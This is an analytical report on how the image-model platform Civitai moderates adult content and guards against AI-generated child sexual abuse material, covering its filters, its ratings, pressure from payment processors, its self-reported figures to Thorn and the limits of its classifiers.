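# Civitai's content moderation: mature content and the protection of minors

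## What Civitai is and what it forbids about minors

Civitai is a website where people share open image-generation models, post the pictures they make with them, and generate new pictures on the company's servers. Justin Maier founded it and was its chief executive in 2024, when Civitai announced that it was joining an industry pledge on child safety. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has backed the company, according to 404 Media's May 2025 story *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users pay for generation with Buzz, a currency they buy on the site.

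Civitai allows much sexual content involving adults, with restrictions, and forbids any sexualized depiction of a minor. Requests for either go through the same prompt box and often use the same models, so the company has to distinguish permitted from forbidden material across a very large volume of text, pictures and model files.

404 Media called Civitai "a huge platform". Civitai counted 710,256 user reports of violations in roughly the first year after it joined the pledge, according to *Safety by Design*, the annual progress report of the child-safety nonprofit Thorn (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025).

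TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* describes how the site split in two in April 2026, when civitai.com became the safe-for-work version and mature content moved to civitai.red. The company's weekly changelogs, which Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, show both sites running in November 2026, with generators for images, video and 3D objects and a tool for training models. The two sites share one stock of models. A model can have a different title, description and cover on each site, but its files, versions and download count are the same.

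### Base models, LoRAs and the two ways to run them

A base model is a general image generator, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, that its developer trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. The result is a file of numerical weights, and anyone who has the file and a good enough graphics card can run the model. A person who wants it to draw a particular character or work in a particular style can train it further and share the altered version.

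Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, requires less computation because it leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of the model holds a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, W. LoRA training learns two thin grids, B (1,000 by 8) and A (8 by 1,000), and the image software then uses W + BA in place of W. Training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The resulting file is small, and a hobbyist can make one from a modest set of pictures.

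A LoRA works only when loaded on top of a base model, and users often load several together. This complicates moderation, because a file that looks harmless alone may be harmful when combined with others. Portnoff and Simpson describe the underlying problem as compositional generalization, in which a model that has learned both adult sexual content and non-sexual pictures of children can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse imagery.

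Civitai's control over a picture depends on where the model runs. With the on-site generator, the user picks a model and types a prompt, and Civitai's servers run the model and return the picture. The company can read the prompt, scan the output, and load an add-on that suppresses a chosen concept, which it calls a semi-permeable membrane. It also writes a job number into each picture's metadata, which lets staff trace the picture to the account that made it, although Portnoff and Simpson point out that users can remove the metadata.

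Users run downloaded models on their own computers. Civitai can inspect a model's file, description and sample pictures while they are on the site, but it cannot see the prompts that users later type or the pictures that result. It therefore restricts certain models to on-site generation. Invoke, which offers image-generation software both as a hosted service and as an open-source program, similarly told Thorn that all its figures on abusive prompts came from the hosted service because it cannot collect any from the open-source version.

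Deleting a model from Civitai also does not remove copies that people have already made. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how archivists re-uploaded models that Civitai had removed to Hugging Face, another model-sharing platform. They also built a separate website where visitors could find a working copy of a deleted model by entering its name, old Civitai link or digital fingerprint. The story is about models of real people and does not concern minors, but any file can be re-uploaded in the same way.

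### The rules on minors

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Thorn's definition includes lewd pictures and pictures that focus on the genitals, even if the child is not engaging in sexual activity. The age at which a person stops being a minor varies by jurisdiction. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI, so the term covers both fully generated pictures and real photographs with generated elements added. Thorn also uses a broader term, child sexual exploitation material, for any image, video or audio that sexualizes children, as well as grooming messages, sexual extortion, advertisements and requests for CSAM, and text that promotes sexual interest in children.

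Civitai's terms of service prohibit all of these, according to the company's account to Thorn for the year to April 2025. They also prohibit uploading models to the site, or using models there, to generate CSAM, sexually exploitative depictions of children, or photorealistic depictions of minors.

The last of these prohibitions is the broadest because it applies even to images with no sexual content, such as a realistic picture of a child eating breakfast. Civitai applies a similar standard to pictures that users upload to train a LoRA on its servers. It flags photorealistic depictions of minors, and it checks any dataset that shows minors in any style for adult sexual content.

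A ban that broad makes sense on Civitai, though it would look excessive on most image sites. If a model can combine innocent pictures of children with sexual pictures of adults, keeping out realistic pictures of children removes one half of the combination. Moderators also no longer have to decide whether a realistic picture of a child is suggestive, only whether it shows a child.

Judging whether a sexual image depicts a minor is still hard. Metaphysic, a visual-effects company that reported to Thorn alongside Civitai, said its software for detecting sexual content was around 95% accurate and its tools for estimating age generally performed worse. An error about age matters more on Civitai than on a site that bans nudity altogether, because a sexual picture can be lawful and permitted if the subject is 20 but is forbidden if the subject is 16. A generated person has no real age to look up,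 so a moderator can only judge how old the figure appears and what the surrounding text implies.

### Drawn characters and stated ages

Much of the work on Civitai is not photorealistic, and its training tool supports several model families that hobbyists favor for anime. The ban on photorealism doesn't apply to drawn children, so moderators have to judge whether the picture sexualizes the child. Under the rules as Civitai described them, a drawing of a schoolgirl at a bus stop is acceptable, but an explicit drawing of the same character is a sexually exploitative depiction of a child. Reasonable moderators may disagree about drawings between these two, where the judgment depends on details such as swimsuits, camera angles, poses and facial expressions.

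According to Portnoff and Simpson, Civitai told Thorn that defining consistent guidelines for stylized or anime-styled children "has been challenging", particularly when moderators must separate innocent content from potentially exploitative content. Moderators pass edge cases to a senior team, which tries to keep decisions consistent, and review sessions refine the criteria over time. This approach is sensible and probably makes decisions more uniform among the cases that reach the senior team. But a case reaches that team only if someone recognizes it as borderline, and criteria worked out in review sessions are hard for users to follow or for outsiders to check.

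The problem is worse when creators declare their characters to be adults. Anime artists often draw grown women with large eyes and slight frames, and in some stories a character with a child's body is said to be several hundred years old. An uploader can also write "25 years old" in a prompt or a model description. In its statement on stylized children, Civitai doesn't specify how much a stated age counts. Anyone could evade the rule by typing a number if the stated age were decisive, but moderators who ignored it completely would remove many drawings of characters whom most viewers take for adults.

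The way the company reviews models is a partial clue. Its software checks a model's metadata, tags, filenames and pictures for signs of minors, then, where relevant, considers those signs together with the prompt. Because it checks both text and appearance, an adult age in the description would not by itself clear a model whose sample pictures show children. A published rule would help most if it explained how human moderators then resolve the conflict between the stated age and the pictures.

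Other companies face the same question, but it matters less for them because they allow less sexual content. Google told Thorn that it identifies obscene drawings of children, including cartoons, and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organization that receives reports of CSAM. Google therefore treats at least some drawn material as more than a breach of its own rules.

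### The Safety by Design commitments

Most of the detail about Civitai's rules and their enforcement comes from a voluntary pledge. On April 23, 2024, Thorn (2024) announced that it and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society, had secured commitments from nine companies to guard against AI-generated CSAM and other sexual harms to children. The nine were Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon and Invoke have also committed. Civitai was one of the companies that helped Thorn and All Tech Is Human set out the principles in the accompanying paper.

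The Safety by Design principles cover three stages of a model's life. Under "Develop", companies promise to keep abuse material out of training data, to test whether their models can produce it, and to make generated pictures identifiable as such. Under "Deploy", they promise to block abusive requests and outputs, to host models responsibly, and to encourage developers to document safety measures. Under "Maintain", they promise to remove tools built for abuse, to invest in research, and to fight abuse material on their platforms.

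Civitai trains no base models of its own, so the promises about training data and testing barely apply to it, and Thorn found no gap there. The hosting promise, which matters far more, commits companies to host other people's models "in a way that minimizes the hosting of models that generate AIG-CSAM". This is considerably weaker than a promise to host none, but Thorn still judged that Civitai had not carried out parts of it, including any testing of new models before they go online.

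Each company also agreed to publish updates. Thorn recommended quarterly reports for everyone, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke accepted that schedule, while the larger companies chose to report once a year, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). Civitai submitted its first report in July 2024 (Portnoff, 2025). As a result, Civitai, a small and controversial company, has a fuller public record for that first year than most of the larger signatories.

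### How far to trust the self-reports

Thorn gathered its information by survey. Companies could point to transparency reports they had already published, answer Thorn's questions about the steps they had taken and the numbers they had recorded, or do both. Thorn held follow-up interviews with some companies. Companies that answered the survey could also have Thorn compare their answers with their commitments and list what remained undone, and Civitai's entries include such lists. Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn did not audit, investigate or independently confirm any of this information.

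Thorn found no gap between the safeguards Civitai had promised for prompts and generated pictures and those it reported having implemented. Because both the promises and the reports came from Civitai, this finding doesn't show how well the safeguards work. A filter that missed half of all violating prompts would get the same result as one that caught nearly all of them, as long as Civitai had promised a filter and reported running one.

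The self-reports are still useful, partly because they include unflattering admissions. In October 2024, Civitai reported no progress since July and cited other work priorities, according to Thorn's (2025) summary of the quarterly reports. It seems reasonable to trust what Civitai says it lacks more than its totals of blocked prompts and banned accounts. Nobody outside the company has checked those totals, and they may reflect heavy abuse, effective detection or loose counting.

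Outside audits would help, though the law complicates one kind. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids anyone to create CSAM, or attempt to, even to test a safety system. An auditor therefore cannot ask a model for CSAM and count how often it complies. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year's lessons, calls for structured public-private partnerships so that such tests can be done lawfully. An auditor could still examine Civitai's logs, its written guidelines or a sample of its moderators' decisions.

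Civitai's fullest account of its own moderation is also getting old. Thorn has moved every company to annual reporting, but in August 2026 its list of progress reports still ended with the one for April 2024 to April 2025. The next report was not necessarily late, since the first annual report appeared about six months after the period it covers. But the existing account is a year older than the split into two sites, and some of it may no longer hold. For example, Civitai told Thorn that users could not upload pictures as input to the image and video models on its servers. In November 2026 the company added an image model to the generator that accepts reference images, according to Releasebot. If users can supply those images themselves, Civitai has to check uploaded images as well as text.

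## The rules on mature content and the pressure to tighten them

Civitai gives each image one of five content levels. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) lists them, and the company defines them roughly as follows.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| PG | Safe for work |
| PG-13 | Revealing clothing, violence, light gore |
| R | Adult subject matter, some nudity, explicit violence or killing |
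| X | Explicit nudity, sexual objects or surroundings |
| XXX | Openly sexual images, and the most disturbing ones of any kind |

The scale covers violence as well as sex, so a battlefield scene with graphic deaths and a picture of a half-undressed woman can both be rated R. Civitai treats R and above as not safe for work (NSFW), and Ghosh and colleagues use the same threshold. A count of images "rated R or above" may therefore include images that are not pornographic.

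Software assigns the level, and users help correct it through Knights of New Order, a rating game that Civitai launched in May 2025. Players submit millions of ratings a month, according to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025).

On the pages that Ghosh and colleagues collected, which run to January 2025, visitors' own browsing preferences determined what they saw. With "blur mature content" switched on, the site blurred explicit images and showed only their ratings, and in rare cases it hid an image completely behind a warning. With the setting off, every image was visible. This setting helps adults avoid pictures they don't want to see, but it does little to stop a teenager who wants to see them.

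Since spring 2025, Civitai has also hidden content posted without sufficient metadata, the record of how a picture was made, such as its prompt and model. This record gives moderators more information than the picture alone, but someone who made a picture on their own computer can edit the record before uploading.

### How much of the site is mature

Maier argued in 2023 that less than 20 percent of the site's content was "PG-13 or above", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, published that December. A Civitai user quoted in the same story put the NSFW share at 90 percent, presumably a guess.

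Later studies reported figures well above Maier's. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, which examined metadata from Civitai's images and models, found that the NSFW ratio rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Ghosh and colleagues counted bounties, which are paid requests for a model, picture or other file. Of the 4,847 posted between October 2023 and January 2025, 43% had at least one example image rated R or higher and 17% had one rated XXX.

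The three figures count different things. Maier's threshold was the lowest, since PG-13 includes merely revealing clothing. Counting only R and above would have made his share even smaller and the gap wider. A different denominator could narrow the gap, since he may have counted everything on the site, whereas Ghosh and colleagues counted a whole bounty as NSFW if a single example image was. People may also be more likely to pay for a request when the subject is sexual.

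Counts of mature content also depend on the rating system used. Ghosh and colleagues ran the bounty images through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged something in 1,476 of the 4,704 bounties that had images, or 31%. Its results matched Civitai's ratings for 77% of bounties, and for 84% when the researchers treated R as safe. Civitai's ratings are therefore somewhat stricter than OpenAI's, which raises any count based on them. But OpenAI's service flagged 23% of these bounties for sexual content alone, more than Maier's upper limit for all content rated PG-13 or higher.

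Maier's claim could still have been true of a larger pool of content, such as one that included every model and comment. But if it referred to the pictures a visitor was likely to see, it is hard to reconcile with a study that found 41% eleven months earlier.

### Suppliers and payment processors

Civitai depends on other companies to run its servers and process its payments, and some of them object to its mature content. The first serious break came in December 2023 with OctoML, which then generated Civitai's images on rented Amazon servers. 404 Media had reported that OctoML executives thought some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML added a filter so strict that it blocked the prompt "woman nude", then ended the relationship. Civitai told users to complain to OctoML and soon announced that it had found a possible replacement and that NSFW generation might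 return the next day.

Payment processors are harder to replace. A website needs one to charge a customer's card, and the processor has to satisfy the banks and card networks behind it, so any of them can refuse a legal type of business. If a processor leaves over pornography, the site also can't take card payments for unrelated content, such as landscape images.

Stripe once handled Civitai's payments even though it refuses to serve the adult industry, and 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* criticized Stripe for this inconsistency. Civitai also used a processor called Paddle and told users that the checkout would open on a separate address, Civitai.green.

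The company gave its fullest account of the pressure in October 2025. Civitai (2025) wrote that payment processors had told it in January of that year to remove NSFW content entirely or lose the ability to process payments. Neither better moderation nor less adult content would have satisfied them. Only Civitai has described this ultimatum, and it did not name the processors. The company then spent months approaching "high-risk" processors, which accept businesses that others turn away but have strict requirements of their own.

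In April 2025, Civitai introduced the first new rules, which banned depictions of incest and self-harm, along with fetish content involving urine, vomit, menstruation or diapers, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also banned images of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Civitai left content showing real people up for the time being, but made it harder to find and stopped users from making money from it. The metadata requirement was part of the same changes.

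Civitai's announcement attributed the changes to growing scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public. Later, in November 2025, Civitai described the new content categories as a response to the needs of payment processors. It said its new moderation tools had taken the categories "from requirement to production in hours".

The concessions did not persuade the processor to stay. On May 20, 2025, Civitai warned in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that card payments would stop that Friday, but the processor left a day early. Without a replacement, users couldn't buy Buzz or renew a membership by card. Creators stood to lose money too, because Civitai bases the pool of money it pays them on the previous month's revenue. The company offered annual memberships and bulk packs of Buzz before the cutoff, promised to accept cryptocurrency and US bank transfers, and expected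 card payments to return the following month.

On May 22, Civitai banned all models and images based on real people at any content level, including PG portraits of celebrities. Its *Policy Update* (2025) lists fan art of Indiana Jones that looks like Harrison Ford as one example. The company cited the Take It Down Act, which had become US law that week, and the European Union's AI Act as reasons for the ban. It also said the ban was required to continue talks with "specialist payment partners" and had to be complete within the week.

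Pressure from payment partners explains more of the rule than the Take It Down Act does. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes the act as targeting nonconsensual AI-generated adult content. That gives a website good reason to remove fake nudes, but it hardly requires removing content that shows a fully clothed Indiana Jones. The payment partners also set the one-week deadline.

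Card payments did not return in June. Civitai tried gift cards and cryptocurrency, and it reported that the number of users buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Its competitor Tensor.Art came under the same pressure and announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* called payment processors the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily put online. This somewhat overstates their power over Civitai, which refused to drop NSFW content despite losing more than half its paying users.

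### Stability AI's license and the UK's age checks

Two more restrictions in July 2025 came from outside the payment industry. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, changed its acceptable use policy to prohibit sexually explicit content from July 31. Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's "core models", including the Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 families, from its on-site generator, along with 563 LoRAs and other derivatives. It also deleted images rated R or above that users had made with any of these models. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) put the number of deleted images at fewer than 6,000 and gave uploaders seven days to save copies.

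The policy had little effect because it left the most important models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the many derivatives of SDXL, available for NSFW generation. The 563 withdrawn derivatives had seen little use, and people could still download them and run them at home, where the license was the only barrier to making explicit pictures. Other developers' licenses now impose similar limits. In October 2026 Civitai began putting an "SFW only" badge on base models whose licenses prohibit mature content, according to Releasebot.

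Civitai chose to block visitors from the United Kingdom from 11:59 p.m. UTC on July 24, 2025. *Implementation of age verification requirements under the Online Safety Act 2023* (Antoniou, 2025) explains that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, required every platform hosting pornographic content to use "highly effective" age assurance by July 25. A Privacy Guides forum thread, *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, preserves the notice shown to British visitors, in which Civitai objected to biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Civitai concluded that a team of its size could not manage compliance.

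In *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a Slashdot user writing as Shakes Fist complained that the UK was blocking one of the world's largest AI resources. Civitai itself did the blocking, to avoid duties it considered too expensive. Cost may well have been the real obstacle, since the company had lost its card payments two months earlier. But Civitai still blocked a whole country rather than establish which visitors were adults, as the government required.

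### Civitai Green and civitai.red

Civitai restored card payments through a separate site. It had launched Civitai Green in August 2025 as a filtered, safe-for-work view of the main site. On October 13 it turned Green into a standalone platform with its own version of Buzz, which users could buy by credit card through Stripe. The main site kept its NSFW content and did not accept card payments.

Buzz now came in three colors. Users bought Green Buzz for Civitai Green and Yellow Buzz for the main site, and earned Blue Buzz free through activity on either. From that day, Blue Buzz paid only for safe-for-work images. Civitai said the processors required this and that it would also deter people who used free generations to test harmful prompts against its safety systems. The deterrent effect is plausible, since each attempt now costs money and a purchase may leave a trail. However, users could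 still spend Blue Buzz on training LoRAs, because Civitai classed training as safe-for-work "infrastructure". Someone could therefore train a LoRA for explicit images with free credit and pay only to generate the images.

In the same announcement, Civitai promised that civitai.com would remain its "freedom-first platform" and that this "hasn't changed and won't change". Six months later, the company split the site in two, moving mature content to civitai.red and using civitai.com for the version that payment companies would accept.

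According to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, the mature site has accepted only cryptocurrency since the split. Sogni sells a competing service and has an interest in making Civitai sound inconvenient, but the claim fits what happened in 2025. Civitai still uses the colored currencies in some form. Under the October 2026 rules reproduced by Releasebot, contest winners on civitai.red can choose Green or Yellow Buzz, while winners on civitai.com receive Green.

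Civitai's two sites share models, so to keep mature material off civitai.com, Civitai checks each model's listing there as the creator types it and again when the creator saves it. In October 2026, Civitai revised both sites' terms to explicitly prohibit violence against minors, including pictures whose violent setting only implies harm to a child. The terms exempt ordinary play and minor accidents.

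It is less clear whether civitai.red checks its visitors' ages. Civitai's changelogs from early October to late November 2026 include no age check, though the company could have introduced one earlier. In October it fixed a bug that had sent signed-out visitors to a login page when they followed a link from civitai.com to civitai.red. At least some pages on the mature site therefore open without an account, and a check made only at sign-up would miss visitors who don't have one.

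### Objections from users and critics

Many users thought Civitai was giving up what made it worth visiting. "Now it's like any other", one wrote in 2023, after OctoML's filter was introduced. In May 2025, after the new rules had failed to preserve card payments, users asked why Civitai didn't reverse the rules. Civitai answered that other payment processors would not begin talks without them.

Others tried to save the models before Civitai removed them. An archiving group on Discord grew to more than 100 members, although Maiberg reports that many models of real people disappeared sooner than the group expected. The Blue Buzz change angered different users, those who made NSFW images without paying. Civitai conceded that the change hit them hardest and said "the alternative was no Civitai at all".

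Critics complained that Civitai had acted too late, and only when its revenue was at risk. Maiberg, who had covered the site for 404 Media since 2023, attributed the 2025 changes to pressure from payment processors and to the outlet's reporting. He wrote that Civitai had always banned nonconsensual sexual images, but it hosted models of real people alongside models of specific sex acts, and users combined the two on their own computers. The company continued to host both kinds of model through two years of coverage and ended the practice in the week a payment partner set a deadline.

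Civitai has not really denied this. It says that its safety measures were already strong and that processors objected to open model sharing as such. According to Civitai, Stripe accepted Civitai Green because the company could show its partners how much control it had over content, which made moderation a "competitive advantage". That may be true, but it also describes a company moderating to satisfy a commercial partner, and the site Stripe agreed to serve had no NSFW content.

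The critics have good evidence about the April and May rules, because Civitai itself named payment companies as the reason. Their case is weaker if they mean that the company never acts without a financial threat. Civitai joined the child-safety pledge in April 2024, months before the ultimatum it describes, although by then it had already lost OctoML over the kind of images the pledge addresses.

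Civitai's longer-term plan to make itself harder to pressure, which it calls deCivitai, would let anyone run their own Civitai community with their own rules, with all the communities connected through shared open-source software. Civitai presented this as a way to ensure that no payment processor or government could shut creative AI down. Each operator would decide which content to allow and whether to check users' ages, and a payment company that cut off one operator would have no leverage over the others.

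## How prompts and images are checked

Civitai added an automatic safeguard against sexual images of minors on December 5, 2023, the day 404 Media reported on leaked Slack messages in which OctoML staff had raised the possibility of child pornography. OctoML had decided to keep working with Civitai anyway, and stopped only after the story appeared. In the messages, staff also expressed alarm about one model, then the third most downloaded on Civitai, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023).

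OctoML filtered explicit images, and Civitai introduced two other measures. One blocked prompts that paired certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, although 404 Media found that the generator still made sexual images of other celebrities. The other was an embedding, a small learned file that image software treats like an extra word in the prompt. Civitai applied it whenever a prompt contained a mature theme or keyword, to steer the model away from drawing children. Users couldn't switch it off. Civitai acknowledged that the embedding might only push the model in that direction, as far as the technology allowed.

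In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Goldman reports Maier's complaint that 404 Media's coverage used figures from June 2023, when the generator was still in internal testing. The figure of 60% NSFW content came from just 50,000 images, and by the time of the interview users were generating 3 million a day. His objection to the percentage is fair, but it doesn't address OctoML's concern about minors.

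The embedding's use also roughly indicates how common mature requests were. By the evening of December 5, Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images. If those came from about one day of use, nearly half of that day's images came from prompts with a mature theme or keyword. Maier's figure of under 20% covered only images that users posted, and people presumably post a small share of what they generate.

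### From prompt to report

Portnoff and Simpson describe how Civitai handled a request to the on-site generator in the year to April 2025. Software first checked the prompt for keywords. According to Civitai, at the start of 2025 this check used regular expressions (search patterns that match words and their variants) covering 18,000 concepts and permutations. OpenAI's moderation service also scanned the prompts. Keyword rules are fast and predictable, but they handle context badly. The word "girl", for example, may refer to a woman of 30.

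A classifier therefore also checks the prompt, along with the user's earlier prompts. Several earlier requests on the same subject can change the likely meaning of an ambiguous one. However, earlier prompts may also make an innocent prompt look suspicious.

If the software detects an attempt to make AI-generated CSAM, the user immediately sees a warning, and repeated attempts lead to suspension. Civitai said human reviewers also look at every flagged prompt. Users submitted 338,292 violating prompts in the first year, more than 900 a day.

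If the request goes ahead, the model produces a picture and a second set of classifiers scans it for signs of a minor and for sexual or mature content. A moderator reviews whatever they flag. Civitai reports confirmed AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which has taken reports from companies and the public since 1998, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The company can also ban the account, delete the picture and block anyone from uploading it again.

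Civitai said its reports name the model that made the picture, when the company knows which one it was, and that it audits the reports internally for correct labels. An unlabeled synthetic picture can lead investigators who are trying to find real children in danger to search for a child who doesn't exist.

The scan of finished pictures is newer than the other checks. Thorn's first report found that Civitai did not automatically filter the generator's output. Thorn first mentions the scan in its account of November 2024 to January 2025. Before then, a picture apparently reached the user without an automatic check if its prompt had passed the text filter. Even so, Civitai had counted more than 100 AI-generated CSAM outputs by October 2024, presumably by reviewing flagged prompts and user reports.

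In March 2025, Civitai added a vision-language model, which takes a picture and written instructions and responds in text. It also began working with Moonbounce, a company whose software lets moderators write a policy, test it on hundreds of images and revise it within minutes. Previously, a developer had to write each new rule and get it reviewed, which took days. Civitai concluded that "speed of iteration matters more than initial accuracy". That is reasonable for choosing between a PG-13 and an R rating, which someone can correct later. It is much less reassuring for CSAM, because the user may have saved the picture before Civitai fixes the rule.

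Civitai told Thorn that it spent about a quarter of its development time on moderation tools over the year. It is less clear how often Civitai checked that its safeguards still worked. In October 2024 it told Thorn that it did so weekly or daily, but the next two reports gave the interval as three months.

### How a membrane suppresses a concept

Filters check the prompt before generation and the image afterward. A semi-permeable membrane (SPM) changes what the model draws during generation. Mengyao Lyu and colleagues introduced SPMs in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2024) and tested them on about 40 concepts and seven image models.

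An SPM resembles a very thin LoRA. A layer of the model normally multiplies its input, x, by a grid of weights, W. With the membrane in place, the software computes

Wx + (s · x) r

where s and r are two learned lists of numbers. The product s · x is a single number that measures how strongly the unwanted concept is present in the input, and r is the direction in which to push the layer's output in response. When s · x is close to zero, the layer behaves almost as it did before, which is why the membrane is "semi-permeable". For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer, this takes 2,000 numbers, against 16,000 for a LoRA with grids eight wide.

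Suppose a company wants to stop an image model from drawing a trademarked cartoon dog. The model makes pictures by repeatedly predicting the noise in an image and removing it. During training, the company gives the model a prompt for the cartoon dog and adjusts s and r until the model predicts the noise it originally predicted for a substitute, such as an ordinary dog or an empty prompt. Training also penalizes changes to the model's predictions for other concepts, so that cats and landscapes come out as before. When someone uses the model, the software compares their prompt with the unwanted concept and adjusts the strength of the membrane accordingly.

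Civitai trained several SPMs on separate concepts and merged them into one. It said they were meant to prevent certain combinations of content, which fits a site that permits sexual pictures of adults and so cannot block all nudity. An SPM works on the model's internal calculations, so it should be more precise than the 2023 embedding, which acted through the prompt.

How well Civitai's version works is unknown. Lyu and colleagues tested other concepts, and creating CSAM is illegal even for testing, which rules out the most direct check. Civitai could still measure how often a model draws children in non-sexual scenes with the membrane switched on.

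### Uploaded pictures and training data

Civitai also scans uploaded images for the same signs of minors and mature content. In mid-2024 it used its own classifiers and Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service. By January 2025 it was using tools from Hive, a content-moderation company. It also compares uploads with a database of known people to catch sexual deepfakes, but did not identify the database.

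Users can report almost anything on the site, including generated pictures, and reported pictures go to human reviewers. In April 2025, people who searched the site for abuse material saw no warning, and Civitai said it was still working out which terms should trigger one and how to word it without accusing people.

Civitai uses hash matching to stop people from reposting pictures it has removed. Software reduces each new upload to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of removed pictures. The list covers only pictures that Civitai itself has found.

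Other companies match uploads against lists of images that child-safety organizations and other platforms have already identified as CSAM. Civitai did not do this in July 2024, when it said it was seeking a license for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing software, so it could use NCMEC's list. It was still seeking the license according to the report for the year to April 2025.

These lists do little against newly generated pictures, which nobody has had time to add. They are most useful for checking uploads, including the pictures people supply to train a LoRA. Civitai said it checked every training dataset with metadata analysis, Hive's tools and human review. By its account, it found 74 instances of CSAM in them and reported all 74 to NCMEC, none as AI-generated. This suggests that users tried to train models on pictures of real abuse, although a few datasets could account for all 74. Without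 a verified list, Civitai had to recognize each of those pictures for itself, even if other platforms had identified them years earlier.

Civitai may have closed this gap since. In November 2025 it listed a partnership with Thorn to detect CSAM in both generated and uploaded content. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes Thorn's technology, which Hive resells, as a combination of hash matching and a classifier for new material. Civitai already used other Hive tools, so it would be a little surprising if it had adopted the classifier without the matching. But Civitai did not say which parts it uses, so the addition of verified lists is unconfirmed. Under the partnership, Thorn now helps run the safeguards whose progress it reports on.

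### What the counts measure

The table shows the unaudited running totals that Civitai gave Thorn, all starting in April 2024.

| | By October 2024 | By January 2025 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts | over 120,000 | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Warnings shown | over 120,000 | 1,262,555 | 1,691,460 |
| AI-generated CSAM from the generator | over 100 | 178 | 191 |
| AI-generated CSAM across the site | over 100 | 178 | 242 |
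| CSAM across the site | 2 | 61 | 91 |
| CSAM in training datasets | not given | not given | 74 |
| Accounts banned | not given | 17,436 | 21,842 |

Civitai reported all the instances of CSAM and AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, but the total number of reports is uncertain because the categories may overlap. Civitai sent 333 reports in the first year if the site-wide figures include the generator and the training datasets, and 598 if they don't. The site-wide figure for AI-generated CSAM appears to include the generator, since both entries for January are 178. The bans are even harder to interpret because they cover various kinds of violations.

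In October 2024 Civitai said it showed a warning each time it blocked a prompt, so the two totals matched. In both later reports, there are exactly five times as many warnings as violating prompts. Civitai says this is because it warns people earlier, before it has established what they intend. That would produce more warnings than violations, but is unlikely to produce a ratio of exactly five twice. The company probably multiplied one number to get the other, in which case the figure of 1.69 million warnings adds no information beyond the number of violating prompts.

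Changes over time are ambiguous too. The count of CSAM instances across the site rose from 2 to 61 in a single quarter, the same quarter in which Civitai began reporting its use of Hive. Better detection is at least as likely to explain the rise as a thirtyfold increase in abuse. Between January and April 2025, Civitai recorded about 86,000 more violating prompts but only 13 more AI-generated CSAM outputs, far fewer outputs per violating prompt than before. Blocking may have become more effective, or the scanner may have missed more images.

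The number of reports a company sends to NCMEC depends heavily on what it chooses to report. Invoke had no system for detecting abuse in its generated pictures, so it reported people for their prompts. It detected 3,302 violating prompts and sent 3,302 reports. Civitai detected about a hundred times as many but sent at most 598 reports, because it reported only pictures, and only after a moderator had confirmed them. Under Invoke's policy, Civitai would have sent more than 338,000 reports, even though its generator would have been no safer or more dangerous.

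Invoke's own count rose from 73 in October 2024 to 2,822 in January 2025. Between those reports, Invoke replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, which it said erred on the side of false positives.

National figures also depend on reporting rules. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains that US law requires companies to report CSAM promptly once they become aware of it, but not to look for it. A company that looks less will therefore report less. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes a rise in child sex trafficking reports, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, to a law that expanded what platforms must report. Total reports to the CyberTipline fell by 43% in 2024, partly because several incidents were bundled into one report, according to Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report Says About Child Safety*.

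More reports are not always better. The Washington Times (2026) describes investigators wasting time on false positives, and a senator's complaint that some companies had sent NCMEC too little usable data. Civitai's human review probably spares investigators some false positives. But under the process Civitai described, a person who repeatedly asks for CSAM and never gets an image loses their account, and Civitai has no confirmed image to report.

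### Rare violations and imperfect classifiers

Civitai told Thorn that its in-house image classifiers were 75% to 80% accurate. When violations are very rare, a classifier with that accuracy will flag more acceptable images than violations.

Prompts that violated Civitai's rules made up 0.027% of all requests up to January 2025, or 270 in a million. Suppose the same share of images breaks the rules, and a classifier correctly identifies 80% of violating images and 80% of permitted ones.

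| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 270 violating images | 216 | 54 |
| 999,730 permitted images | 199,946 | 799,784 |

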